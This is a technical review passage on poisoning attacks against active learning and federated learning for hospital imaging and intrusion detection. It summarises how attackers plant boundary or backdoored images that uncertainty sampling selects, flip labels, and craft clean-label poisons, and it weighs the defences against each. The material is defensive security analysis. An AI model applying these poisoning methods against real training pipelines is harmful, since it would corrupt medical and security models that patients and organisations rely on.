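An uncertainty-based acquisition function gives a high score to any image that is hard for the model to classify, whatever its source, including one that an attacker made hard on purpose. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, points out that an attacker who places examples near the decision boundary can expect the learner to pick many of them.

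An attacker generally needs a copy of the model, or of part of it, to predict how an image will score. If the annotator is honest, the image must also harm the model despite having a correct label. Researchers have found ways around both difficulties, but their experiments used a single learner and a single pool, which corresponds to one hospital working alone.

### Tilting the boundary without a wrong label

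In 2014, B. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues published an attack that placed examples near the boundary, but it seems to have relied on an annotator mislabelling some of them. A different group, Miller, Hu and colleagues, showed in *Adversarial Learning* (2017) that false labels were unnecessary.

The first experiment used points on a plane. One class clustered around (−2, 0) and the other around (2, 0), so the best straight boundary was the vertical axis. The learner was a linear support vector machine, which finds the straight line that separates the labelled points with the widest gap. It started with 10 labelled points and a pool of 190, and queried one point at a time. Before each query, the attacker, who knew the current boundary and all the data, added one point on that boundary, at the position likely to help the learner least. The annotator then labelled it correctly.

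A learner that always queried the most uncertain point selected the attacker's point every time. After nine queries, its decision boundary had tilted visibly away from the vertical, even though all nine labels were correct.

Across ten trials, the attack reduced accuracy for about the first 15 queries, but accuracy then recovered. Once the boundary was nearly right, further points planted on it helped to refine it. Recovery took much longer in a second experiment, in which the learner had to tell handwritten 5s from 6s using 784 pixels per image.

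Miller and colleagues also compared ways of choosing queries. On the digits, uncertainty sampling was the best rule without an attack and the worst with one. Random selection did well under attack but poorly without one. A third rule, which queries the example expected to improve the model most, resisted the attack, but it chose too many examples from one class and produced a worse decision boundary with or without an attack. The best compromise mixed the third rule with uncertainty sampling. Accuracy under attack improved as the third rule's share of queries rose from 25% to 75%, while the share made little difference without an attack.

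The attacker in this study is very strong. Miller and colleagues criticise the 2014 attack for assuming that the attacker knows the classifier after every round, but their own attacker knows it too. The assumption is more reasonable in a federation, because every site receives the global model. Some of the planted digits look like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other. In the experiment, a second support vector machine, trained on the whole dataset, labelled them. A person might have refused, and Miller and colleagues note that annotators can reject examples they cannot classify.

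### Using up the label budget

Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, attacked a common way of learning from few labels that combines active learning with transfer learning. In transfer learning, a large network already trained on other data converts each image into a list of numbers, called features. The learner leaves this feature extractor unchanged and trains only a small classifier, the head, on the features.

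The attack alters images slightly so that the extractor produces almost the same features for all of them, whatever they show. The head therefore receives nearly identical inputs that the annotator has labelled "bird", "horse" and "dog". Its predictions for these images stay uncertain, so the acquisition function keeps selecting more of them, and the head learns nothing useful from their labels. The attacker has to know the extractor, which is often publicly available, but not the head or the acquisition function.

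Each learner started with 20 clean labelled examples and then made 500 queries, chosen by entropy. The pool contained 500 poisoned examples and far more clean ones. The datasets, each with ten classes, were STL-10 and CIFAR-10, which contain small photographs, and a set of spoken commands.

| Data | Layers in head | Poisoned examples picked | Expected by chance | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
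|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 1 | 100% | 12.6% | 86% | 35% |
| STL-10 | 2 | 86% | 12.6% | 84% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 1.3% | 43% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83% | 1.3% | 43% | 34% |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 100% | 1.6% | 25% | 14% |
| Spoken commands | 2 | 99.8% | 1.6% | 26% | 14% |

In the first row, all 500 images the learner picked were poisoned, and accuracy fell by more than 50 points, by far the largest drop. With a two-layer head on the same photographs, 430 of the 500 images it picked were poisoned, but accuracy fell by only 14 points.

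Part of the loss must come from having fewer useful labels. The one-layer learner had only its 20 initial clean images, while the two-layer learner obtained 70 more. Müller and Böttinger do not report either learner's accuracy before its first query, so we cannot tell how much harm the contradictory labels did beyond wasting the labelling budget. The wasted labelling alone would be serious for a hospital, since a radiologist would have labelled hundreds of scans with almost no benefit.

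Training the extractor together with the head stopped the attack completely. But this takes much more computing power and many more labels than a project has at the start, so the early rounds would remain exposed.

### Planting a backdoor

Neither of these attacks gives the attacker control over particular predictions. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, planted a backdoor using images designed to attract queries. They describe their attack, ALA, as the first framework to exploit the acquisition function for poisoning. This claim is too strong, because the 2017 and 2021 studies had already done so, and Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, had combined a backdoor trigger with techniques for getting the images selected. ALA adds a systematic measurement of how often the learner picks the poisoned images and how well the backdoor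 then works.

Zhi and colleagues studied a model already in use that its owner wants to adapt to new data. They built the pool of new images by distorting each test image, for example with blur or noise, until the model misclassified it. The attacker has a full copy of the current model and can alter some of the new images before they enter the pool, but not the original training data or the labels.

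The attacker looks for images that belong to the target class and that the model is unsure about, and adds a faint pattern to them as the trigger. Because the trigger may change the model's uncertainty, the attacker tries many small variations and keeps those with the highest entropy. An honest annotator labels these images correctly, and the retrained model learns to associate the pattern with the target class.

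Zhi and colleagues ran ten rounds, labelling 1% of the pool in each. They trained a different network on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (clothing items), CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects) and SVHN (house numbers). The table shows the CIFAR-10 results with 0.5% of the pool poisoned, using the SIG trigger, a wave pattern across the whole image. "Optimised" means after 15 rounds of variation.

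| Acquisition function | Picked in first round, unoptimised | Picked in first round, optimised | Final attack success, unoptimised | Final attack success, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 4.6% | 32.4% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 23.8% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 23.8% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

The attacker poisoned 50 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and the annotator labelled 100 images per round, the same pool and budget as at each hospital in the earlier example. Entropy sampling selected 89.4% of the poisoned images, so about 45 of the first 100 images labelled were poisoned, compared with an average of 0.5 under random choice. Without optimisation, about 12 were still poisoned.

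Such a batch might look suspicious to anyone who examined it as a whole, because all 45 images would have the same correct label. A random batch from ten equally common classes would contain about ten of each.

The backdoor's success rate rose much less than the selection rate. The figures are averages over ten attacks, each aimed at a different class, so a model unaffected by the trigger would score about 10%. With optimised images, the average was 43.7% under entropy and 48.2% under least confidence. When Zhi and colleagues forced all 50 poisoned images into the first round, the average was 46.0%, so getting more of the images selected would have helped the attacker very little.

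The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 94%, which comes from the house-number dataset with 1% of the pool poisoned. The success rate there was already 84.4% with random selection, so attracting queries added only about ten percentage points.

A second trigger, CL, which is based on a small patch, was much weaker even when the learner selected most of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poison, the learner picked 81% of the optimised images in the first round under entropy and 89% under least confidence, but the final success rates were only 25.0% and 26.5%. Forcing all the poisoned images into the first round gave a success rate of 55.1%, so the changes that attracted queries may have weakened this trigger. On the house numbers, the trigger failed, with a success rate of about 10% even when every poisoned image entered training.

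Zhi and colleagues always optimised the images for entropy, even when the learner used margin. Margin looks like the safest of the three uncertainty rules against these images, but the experiment does not show how well the attack would work if an adaptive attacker knew that a hospital used margin and optimised for that instead.

Accuracy on clean images did not reveal the attack. In the CIFAR-10 setting above, the model classified 55.0% of the distorted images correctly when the pool was clean, and 55.2% after the optimised attack with entropy-based querying.

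### How much the attacker has to know

The attack failed when the attacker did not have the target model. Zhi and colleagues prepared poisoned images on one model and planted them in the pool of another, which had a different architecture or only a different random initialization. Both the selection rate and the attack success rate fell to about the level of random selection. Two equally accurate models can be uncertain about different images. Common techniques for making attacks transfer, such as preparing the images on several models at once, did not help.

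With entropy sampling, the learner had picked 89.4% of the optimised images after one round, and the share was the same after ten. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first retraining shifted the decision boundary, so the model's predictions on the remaining images were no longer uncertain. An attacker who can plant images only once therefore depends mostly on the next round of queries.

These results limit what an outside supplier of scans could do without a copy of the model, but they don't rule out every attack. Müller and Böttinger's attacker succeeded while knowing nothing about the head, because the attack depended on the public extractor. A hospital that builds its model on a well-known extractor and leaves that extractor unchanged gives outsiders much of what they need for such an attack.

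An outsider may also be able to submit images to the model and observe its answers. *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025) reports that the Double-Cross attack used up to 520,000 such inputs. A hospital that logged and limited access to its model would probably notice that many.

### Poisoning before or after selection

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mendez studied how much an attacker gains by waiting until the learner has chosen its queries. An attacker who alters images after selection, such as a dishonest labelling firm, knows that all of them will be used in training, whereas the learner may never select some of the images poisoned beforehand.

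The comparison used a simple convolutional image classifier with uncertainty sampling and 15 rounds of 1,500 labels. The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10. Of the two triggers, LIRA adds faint noise to the image and WaNet warps it slightly. Mendez did not try to attract queries, and the poisoned images apparently carried the attacker's false label. The table gives final attack success rates.

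| Dataset | Trigger | 1% poisoned before selection | 1% poisoned after selection | 5% poisoned before selection | 5% poisoned after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Noise | 87% | 99.7% | 62% | 99.96% |
| Digits | Warping | 99% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Noise | 54% | 75% | 86% | 87% |
| Traffic signs | Warping | 63% | 87% | 90% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 81% | 88% | 79% | 97% |
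| CIFAR-10 | Warping | 51% | 89% | 75% | 98% |

The comparison is reasonably fair, although one percentage refers to the whole pool and the other to each queried batch. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the pool is 474 images. The learner labelled 22,500 of the 47,400 images, so it would pick about 225 of the poisoned ones if it selected them at the same rate as clean images. Poisoning 15 images in each of 15 batches also gives 225.

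Poisoning after selection worked better than poisoning beforehand in every row, by as much as 38 points. The size of the gap is uncertain because the results for poisoning beforehand are erratic. With the noise trigger on digits, for instance, success fell from 87% to 62% when the attacker poisoned five times as many images.

In Mendez's thesis, accuracy on clean images of traffic signs fell by 16 to 32 points when the poisoning came before selection and by 9 to 14 points when it came after. Mendez describes the loss of accuracy on clean images as low, but ordinary monitoring would probably detect drops of this size.

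For deeper networks, called ResNet and Inception, Mendez tested only poisoning after selection. The most relevant of these experiments kept the labels correct. The attacker could alter up to 5% of each batch, but only images that already belonged to the target class. With the warping trigger, the success rates were:

| Dataset | Simple network | ResNet | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95% | 61% | 91% |
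| Traffic signs | 44% | 27% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | 100% |

ResNet was the most resistant network on all three datasets, though on CIFAR-10 it was barely more resistant than the simple network. The attack succeeded least often on the traffic signs, probably because they are divided into 43 classes. A batch of 1,500 contains about 35 images of each class, so the attacker often had too few images of the target class to use the full allowance of 75. In a hospital, an attacker who wanted scans classified as healthy would not have this shortage, because most scans are healthy.

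Another of Mendez's experiments suggests that images which attract queries may be poorly suited to planting a backdoor. Using visible patches and false labels, Mendez altered either the queried images about which the model was most certain or those about which it was least certain. With the simple network on CIFAR-10 and 5% of each batch poisoned, the attack succeeded 90% of the time using the most certain images and 33% using the least certain. Mendez attributes this to the model learning more firmly from images it already classifies with confidence. This might also help to explain why ALA's selection rate under entropy nearly quadrupled while its success rate rose by only half. However, the pattern reversed for Inception on traffic signs (55% and 72%). With ResNet on CIFAR-10 the figures were 81% and 7%, but altering the most certain images also reduced clean accuracy by 32 points, so the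 model had partly stopped working.

Mendez also split a trigger into fragments and showed the learner a different one in each round. The finished model still responded to the complete trigger, although inspecting any single round would have revealed only a small part of it. The thesis prints identical figures for several different settings of this experiment, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

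### From small photographs to hospital scans

Small image benchmarks are good for comparing conditions within one experiment. ALA's 89.4% under entropy selection and 0.8% under random selection come from the same pool, network and kind of poisoned image, so the difference must be due to how the learner chose its queries. Experiments this small can also be repeated for every target class and several random starts, which would be difficult with scans that need a radiologist.

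These experiments are a poor guide to the rates a hospital should expect. ALA's final success rate varied widely between datasets that look much alike to a person. With least-confidence sampling, the wave trigger and 0.5% poison, it was 33.6% on clothing, 48.2% on CIFAR-10 and 87.8% on house numbers. The selection rate also depends on the genuine scans, because a planted scan has to outrank the ones the model is uncertain about. A hospital with many ambiguous cases might therefore select fewer planted scans than one with mostly clear cases.

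Miller and colleagues, Müller and Böttinger, Zhi and colleagues, and Mendez all used stored labels or a second classifier instead of a human annotator, so their results do not show whether a person would notice the poisoning. Zhi and colleagues call their triggers imperceptible, but the wave pattern changes pixel values by up to 50, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255. That change may go unnoticed in a blurry photograph 32 pixels wide. A radiologist studying a large greyscale scan could well see the regular stripes, although some scanners also produce faint artefacts.

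In a federation where the other nine hospitals were clean, the 45 poisoned labels would be among 1,000 in total, and the orchestrator would average the poisoned hospital's update with nine clean ones. ALA's figures would apply there only if the attacker had the same model that the hospital uses to rank its scans and the backdoor still worked after the averaging.

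## Experiments on federated learning with malicious sites

Only experiments with several sites can show how much harm a poisoned update still does after it is averaged with clean ones. Most such experiments use ordinary federated learning, in which every site starts with all its data labelled. Applying their results to federated active learning requires assuming that the acquisition function has already picked the poisoned examples, or that the attacker controls the annotator.

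### Relabelling one class

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) studied attackers who can change only the labels at their own sites in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 photographs or Fashion-MNIST clothing images at random among 50 simulated sites, so that every site had a similar mix of images. In each of 200 rounds, the orchestrator picked five sites and averaged their models. The malicious sites, which needed no knowledge of the model, relabelled every image of one class as another, for example every dog as a cat, and otherwise trained honestly.

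The table shows how many percentage points of recall the relabelled class lost, averaged over ten runs. Recall is the share of a class's test images that the model classifies correctly.

| Relabelling | 2% of sites malicious | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs as cats | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Shirts as T-shirts | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |
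| Trousers as dresses | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

With 40% of sites malicious, the model recognised no dogs at all, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because dogs make up a tenth of the test images and the attack barely affected the classes it did not involve. The model got slightly better at recognising cats, presumably because it mistook fewer of them for dogs.

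In a federation of ten hospitals, one malicious hospital would correspond to the 10% column and three to the 30% column. However, the experiment probably overstates how well such a federation would resist poisoning, because the data was divided evenly and every honest site had correctly labelled dogs to counter the false labels. If one cancer centre held most of the malignant scans and relabelled them, the other hospitals would have few correct examples.

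The attack's effect depended heavily on when the malicious sites took part. When they took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered quickly and usually finished about as accurate as without an attack. When they took part only from round 75 onwards, recall on the relabelled class swung widely from round to round, dropping when the orchestrator happened to pick several malicious sites and rising again when it picked fewer.

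The finished model therefore depended partly on which sites took part in the last round. Dog recall was 57.5% if that round included a malicious site and 73.1% if it didn't. For coats relabelled as shirts, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%. With five malicious sites among 50, a random choice of five includes at least one about 42% of the time. Ten hospitals would normally all take part in every round, so the result wouldn't depend on random selection. The malicious hospital would always have a tenth of the weight, whereas a malicious site in these experiments had a fifth in some rounds and none in others.

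The recovery from early poisoning is less reassuring for federated active learning because the false labels in the experiment disappeared when the malicious sites left. A bribed annotator's false labels would stay in the hospital's labelled set, and the poisoned early model might already have influenced the other hospitals' queries.

### Network traffic and the question of detection

Intrusion detection systems classify network traffic as harmless or hostile, and companies could train them jointly without sharing their traffic. Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, found that flipped labels did anywhere from slight to severe harm in such federations, depending on the training settings and the dataset. They also found that the harm was hard to limit when the sites' data differed.

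Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025) reported in *Federated Learning Under Attack* that the orchestrator can easily detect label flipping because it makes accuracy collapse. They also reported that feature poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the labels alone and changes the values of an influential measurement in the traffic records, does damage without being noticed.

About 839,000 training records were divided among ten sites, one of which was malicious and flipped between 1% and 25% of its labels. The table gives the global model's accuracy for some of these settings on both datasets, CIC and UNSW.

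| Labels flipped at the malicious site | Accuracy on CIC | Accuracy on UNSW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 80.3% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 85.5% |
| 3% | 96.8% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 88.2% |
| 25% | 92.0% | 71.0% |

It is hard to believe that the attack caused these results. Flipping 1% of the labels at one site in ten changes about 0.1% of the federation's labels. On CIC that apparently made the model useless, while flipping three times as many had no effect. The recurring accuracies of 96.8% and 3.2% add up to 100%, as they would if the model put every record in the same class and that class varied between training runs. The sites' average losses, between 0.64 and 0.75, are also close to the 0.69 of a model that gives both classes a probability of one half. The network had probably learned very little, with or without the attack.

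The evidence on feature poisoning is no better. Nowroozi and colleagues altered the same measurement in the test records and reported attack success rates mostly above 80%. But in all 13 settings, the success rate is within 3.4 percentage points of the model's ordinary accuracy, even where that accuracy fell to 47%. The paper does not explain which answers counted as successes. If the success rate is the accuracy on the altered records, the attack failed, because the alteration barely changed the model's answers.

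It is still unclear whether an orchestrator can detect label flipping. Tolpegin and colleagues extracted the part of each update that feeds the output for the relabelled class and plotted it in two dimensions. The malicious updates formed a separate cluster, even when only 2% of sites were malicious. But the honest sites all had the same mix of data, so their updates could be expected to be similar. Active learning would probably make honest updates vary more. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a paper on defences, notes that label flipping can also produce updates of ordinary size, so checking size alone may not reveal it.

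The damage also depends on which labels the attacker flips. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, compared three kinds of flipping on heartbeat recordings and handwritten digits. In this variant of federated learning, each site runs only the first layers of the model and a server runs the rest. Random flips, and flips to an opposite label such as "no disease" for "disease", damaged the classifier more than relabelling a single class. An attacker can also use the model's gradients to choose the most harmful flips, as in *Adapt-LFA*, another attack on intrusion detection. A dishonest annotator with access to the hospital's copy of the global model could do the same with the scans in each batch.

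### Altered images with correct labels

A clean-label attack uses no false labels that a second annotator could find. Yang, Zheng and colleagues tested one in *Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT*. They simulated a federation of ten devices, one of them malicious, with five taking part in each round. The attacker aimed to make the global model misclassify one specific image, for example a cat as a dog.

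The attacker takes images of dogs and computes two gradients. One is the change to the model that would make it call a particular cat image a dog. The other is the change that ordinary training on the dog images would cause. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of the dog images slightly until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. Training on the altered images, which are still correctly labelled, then also teaches the model to call the cat a dog.

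Yang and colleagues started the attack when the model had almost converged, after about 80 of 100 rounds. By then the honest sites' updates are small and largely cancel out, so they are less likely to undo the attack. The attack succeeded in all ten trials, each with a different target image, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 95%. The true success rate could still be below 100%, because an attack that works 90% of the time would succeed in all ten trials about a third of the time.

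The paper emphasises that poisoning 1% of the data was enough, but this took 800 rounds of training, compared with 100 when the attacker poisoned all the chosen images. It also reports that the attack defeats Krum and other robust aggregation rules, but the evidence for this is weak because the table meant to show it repeats figures from another table under headings that do not fit them.

In this attack, the malicious site alters images and also trains its local model to stay close to the global one, so that its update does not stand out. An outside supplier of scans could alter the images but could not control the training. A compromised hospital could do both, but in the early query rounds it would have few labelled scans to work with. For example, one per cent of a batch of 100 is a single scan.

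Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, also altered medical images slightly, but mainly to fool an already trained model. Five sites, each with one dominant class, jointly trained a classifier on top of CLIP, a public vision-language model that matches images to written descriptions such as the name of an organ. CLIP's image encoder stayed unchanged. An attacker at one site used the model's gradients to find small changes to tissue images and organ scans that made the model misclassify them.

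The paper reports severe losses of accuracy, especially when the attacker refined the changes to the scans over several steps. It describes these changes as spreading through the federation when the orchestrator combines the updates. But the sites never retrained the encoder, and the paper attributes the errors to the encoder's weaknesses, so the experiment provides little evidence about backdoors or other poisoning during training. It does show that one compromised hospital could compute harmful changes to its own scans. The strongest changes tested were visible by the paper's own measure of image similarity, so a radiologist might notice them.

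### One poisoned hospital among four

*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) used real patients' scans from hospitals. Its model turns an MRI scan of the brain into a synthetic CT scan, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy without exposing the patient to a CT scanner's radiation. Four centres each took part in all 20 rounds of training, and a fifth was used only for testing. The centres used different scanners and settings, so their data differed naturally.

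The attacker blended random noise into both the MRI and CT scans at one centre. At 100% noise, nothing of the original scans remained. The model learns to produce the CT scan, so the CT scan serves as the label, and adding noise to it has an effect like that of a false label.

The table shows the average error at the fifth centre in Hounsfield units, the scale of CT brightness on which water is 0 and air is −1000. Without an attack, the error was 107 with the mean and 109 with the coordinate-wise median.

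| Poisoned centre | Patients | 100% noise, mean | 100% noise, median | 50% noise, mean | 50% noise, median | 10% noise, mean | 10% noise, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 192 | 115 | 122 | 116 | 111 | 111 |
| B | 14 | 223 | 111 | 117 | 115 | 104 | 108 |
| C | 21 | 624 | 124 | 180 | 119 | 119 | 109 |
| D | 29 | 787 | 131 | 207 | 114 | 121 | 109 |

The averaged model was useless everywhere when centre C or D had pure noise. Raggio and colleagues attribute this to the size of the two centres. Centre D has 37% of the patients at the four training centres. Size probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because centre C has only 40% more patients than centre A but caused more than three times the error.

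The median removed most of the damage. With four centres, it is the average of the two middle values for each parameter, so one centre cannot move a parameter outside the range of the other three, however much data it has. When the orchestrator used the median, the error at centre C was 127 with pure noise at centre D, compared with 98 with no attack. Some of this increase may be unavoidable, because the federation had also lost the genuine scans of its largest member.

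This does not contradict the theorem that favours the plain mean under label poisoning, because that theorem does not cover an attacker who also replaces the images.

Raggio and colleagues describe the median's advantage at 10% noise as inconsistent, and suggest that so little noise resembles the natural differences between scanners. The median gave a lower error than the mean at all the other centres when centre C or D was poisoned, but when A or B was poisoned, each rule gave the lower error at some centres. Differences of a few units mean little, since each centre tested the model on only a handful of patients. But a small, systematic error could matter in radiotherapy, because the scan would look anatomically normal while the dose calculated from it was wrong.

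### Small consortia and networks of phones

The federations in the table differ so much in size that their results are hard to compare directly. For example, in *BRFID* (2026), an intrusion detection study, one of three sites flips its labels, while *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) simulates networks of phones.

| Study | Sites | Taking part in each round | Malicious sites | Data across sites | Share of data at one malicious site |
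|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues | 50 | 5 | 2–50% | Same mix everywhere | 2% |
| Nowroozi and colleagues | 10 | Not stated | 10% | Ten parts of one dataset | About 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 10% | Same mix everywhere | 10% |
| Fime and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 20% | One dominant class per site | About 20% |
| Raggio and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 25% | Different hospitals and scanners | 18–37% of patients |
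| *BRFID* | 3 | Not stated | 33% | Different proportions of traffic | About a third |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 1,000–34,000 | 25–50 | Mostly 0.01–1% | Varies by dataset | 0.1% or less on average |

One malicious site makes up a large share of a small consortium. The shared model in *BRFID* consists of 300 decision trees, 100 from each site. Suppose the trees decide by simple majority and the malicious site's trees always vote "harmless". The model then recognises an attack only if at least 151 of the 200 trees from the honest sites do, which is about three quarters of them instead of half.

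Having few sites also makes it harder to tell which update is an outlier. With four hospitals and one possible attacker, Krum would compare each update with just one neighbour. In a network of phones, the orchestrator receives thousands of updates over time, and a single phone's update hardly matters.

A phone network is also protected because the orchestrator picks only a few phones in each round. If 0.1% of phones are malicious and 50 take part, about one round in 20 includes a malicious phone. A malicious hospital in a consortium of ten would normally take part in every round.

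Hospitals have their own security advantages because they know one another, sign contracts and employ people to maintain their software. An attacker also cannot easily create a hundred fake hospitals, the way they might create fake phones.

### How many malicious sites to assume

Shejwalkar and colleagues, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argued that research on poisoning had assumed far too many malicious sites. Studies of leading attacks assumed up to 25%, and studies of defences up to 50%. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. To edit updates, an attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, or rent or build a network of hacked ones. The attacker would also have to avoid malware detection and keep up with changes to Google's software. Anyone who could do this could make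 money more directly, for example by stealing bank logins.

The paper therefore proposed that an attacker who only tampers with data should control at most 0.1% of devices, and one who edits updates at most 0.01%, which are much lower limits. The table shows the resulting accuracy with the plain mean and no defence.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of devices poison their data | 0.01% of devices edit their updates |
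|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that even averaging updates without a defence is highly robust in practice. Their results support this for data poisoning, which lowered accuracy by at most two points. The conclusion is generous for edited updates, because one device in 10,000 sending them lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the three datasets. The figure for one of those datasets, the handwritten characters, is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports a loss of only about two points from the same attack. With a simple defence that shrinks unusually large updates, no attack within the proposed limits lowered accuracy by more than about one point.

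Limiting how much data each device may contribute was also very effective against data poisoning in these experiments. In federated active learning, each hospital's label budget already sets such a limit, provided the orchestrator does not rely on the counts that hospitals declare.

Later work challenged the low limits. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) considers attackers who register fake devices as well as those who break into real ones. Its figures imply a cost of about $1 for a fake device and $100 for a compromised one. In a federation that had 3,400 genuine devices and shrank large updates, compromising 170 devices would cost $17,000 and reduced accuracy by 3.0 points. Adding 1,458 fake devices, 30% of the new total, would cost $1,458 and reduced accuracy by 17.0 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that the operator keeps out fake accounts, so the two papers differ mainly over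 whether the operator can do so.

*BadSampler* (2024) accepts the criticism that earlier attacks were unrealistic and keeps its experiments within the 2022 paper's limits. Xie, Fang and Gong (2025), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, returned to a high share of malicious devices, with one fake device for every five genuine ones. But they also found that the malicious devices in earlier attacks agreed with each other within a round but not from one round to the next, so their effects partly cancelled out. If the attacks tested in 2022 had the same weakness, the 2022 paper may have made federated learning look safer than it is.

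In their 2022 paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues considered edited updates impractical in a consortium of hospitals or banks, because an attacker would have to break into an institution and remain inside its systems throughout training. They tested only poisoned data supplied by some of the institutions' customers or patients. In a simulation with 50 institutions, this data had no effect on accuracy, even when it all came from the customers or patients of just a few institutions.

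That test leaves out the annotator, who works for the hospital and so does not need to break in. It also leaves out targeted errors and backdoors, because the paper studied only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. Tolpegin and colleagues had shown that a model can stop recognising a class while its overall accuracy falls by four points.

The paper's percentages also cannot apply to a small consortium. If one of ten hospitals is malicious, the share is 10%, a hundred times the proposed limit for data poisoning. The hospitals are uncertain whether any of them is malicious, and a simulation cannot estimate how likely that is.

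## Experiments on federated active learning and its closest relatives

None of these experiments tested whether an attacker can influence which examples the annotators see. A limited search of preprints and the web found no study that poisons a federated active learning system directly.

The available experiments compare methods for choosing queries without an attacker present. All the methods assume that the sites follow the procedure, and none checks the annotators' answers. They differ in whose judgement they use to choose queries, which determines what an attacker would have to know or falsify. The closest test of an attack is on a related technique in which the model predicts the missing labels.

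### Choosing with the global or the local model

The simplest design runs an ordinary acquisition function at each site, using either the global or the local model. Zong and Huang compared the two on CIFAR-10. With entropy sampling, the local model did better in all five runs when the sites differed strongly, while the global model did better in all five when the sites were alike but some classes were much rarer than others. Zong and Huang suggest that averaging blurs the global model's uncertainty, while local models at dissimilar sites pick dissimilar examples that add up to a balanced set. If every site is short of the same classes, the examples picked by the local models are short of them too. When the acquisition function selected for variety instead, the global model did better in every setting.

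Their own method, FairFAL, makes this choice separately for each site, from the federation's average balance figure (γ) and the site's own estimate of how far its data differ (d). The rule amounts to using the global model when

d + γ < 0.5

In the earlier example, one dishonest hospital raised γ from 0.20 to 0.28. Honest hospitals with d between 0.22 and 0.30 would then switch from the global to the local model. The switch would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. When Zong and Huang used the model the rule had rejected, accuracy fell by 0.8 points with very different sites and by 1.8 points with similar ones. An attacker has a copy of the global model and could design scans for it, so it might prefer to push hospitals towards that model. But reporting a figure near 0 would lower γ only to 0.18.

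FairFAL also divides each site's label budget evenly among the classes. It groups the unlabelled images by their similarity to the average labelled image of each class, then picks uncertain but varied images from each group. It reached 72.8% accuracy on retinal scans, against 68.3% for random selection, and 73.8% on skin images, against 72.3%. The even division might limit some attacks. The images planted by Zhi and colleagues all belonged to one class, so with ten classes they could take up only about 10 of a hospital's 100 labels if FairFAL sorted them correctly. False labels, however, would distort the class averages and therefore the sorting.

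Selecting data by uncertainty does not always give higher accuracy than selecting it at random. In *METALS*, Aouedi, Jajoo and Piamrat used the global model to choose network traffic for labelling on 100 simulated devices. In each of 50 rounds, 20 devices each labelled 20% of their remaining unlabelled traffic. With federated averaging, final accuracy was 94.82% for random selection, 94.80% for margin, 94.75% for least confidence and 94.22% for entropy.

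A device would take part in about ten rounds and finish with over 90% of its traffic labelled, so the order of labelling could hardly matter. With a labelling budget that large, a federation might as well choose at random, which would also leave an attacker no way to attract queries. Aouedi and colleagues leave it unclear who supplies the labels. In their abstract, the model on each device labels traffic automatically, but their background section mentions a human annotator.

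### Choosing by disagreement

Other methods use both the local and global models. LoGo clusters the pool using the local model, then uses the global model to select the most uncertain example in each cluster. IFAL, from *Inconsistency-Based Federated Active Learning* (Zong, Jin and Huang, 2025), instead looks for examples on which the two models disagree.

At a site with unusual data, the two models disagree partly because they learned from different proportions of each class. IFAL reduces this effect by comparing how each model arranges the examples in its internal representation, instead of comparing class probabilities directly. It also trains a third model at each site, which learns from the site's labels and from the global model's answers. For each unlabelled example, it then measures how far the third model is from the local model (D₁) and from the global model (D₂), and computes

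(D₁ + D₂) × max(D₁/D₂, D₂/D₁)

If the distances are 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 0.6 × 5 = 3.0. If both are 0.5, the score is 1.0, and if both are 0.1, it is 0.2. The formula gives higher scores to examples on which the third model agrees with only one of the others. When all three disagree, Zong and colleagues consider the example likely to be noisy or too hard to learn from yet. IFAL multiplies this score by a second one, which measures disagreement within the local model. It then clusters the highest-scoring examples and queries one from each cluster.

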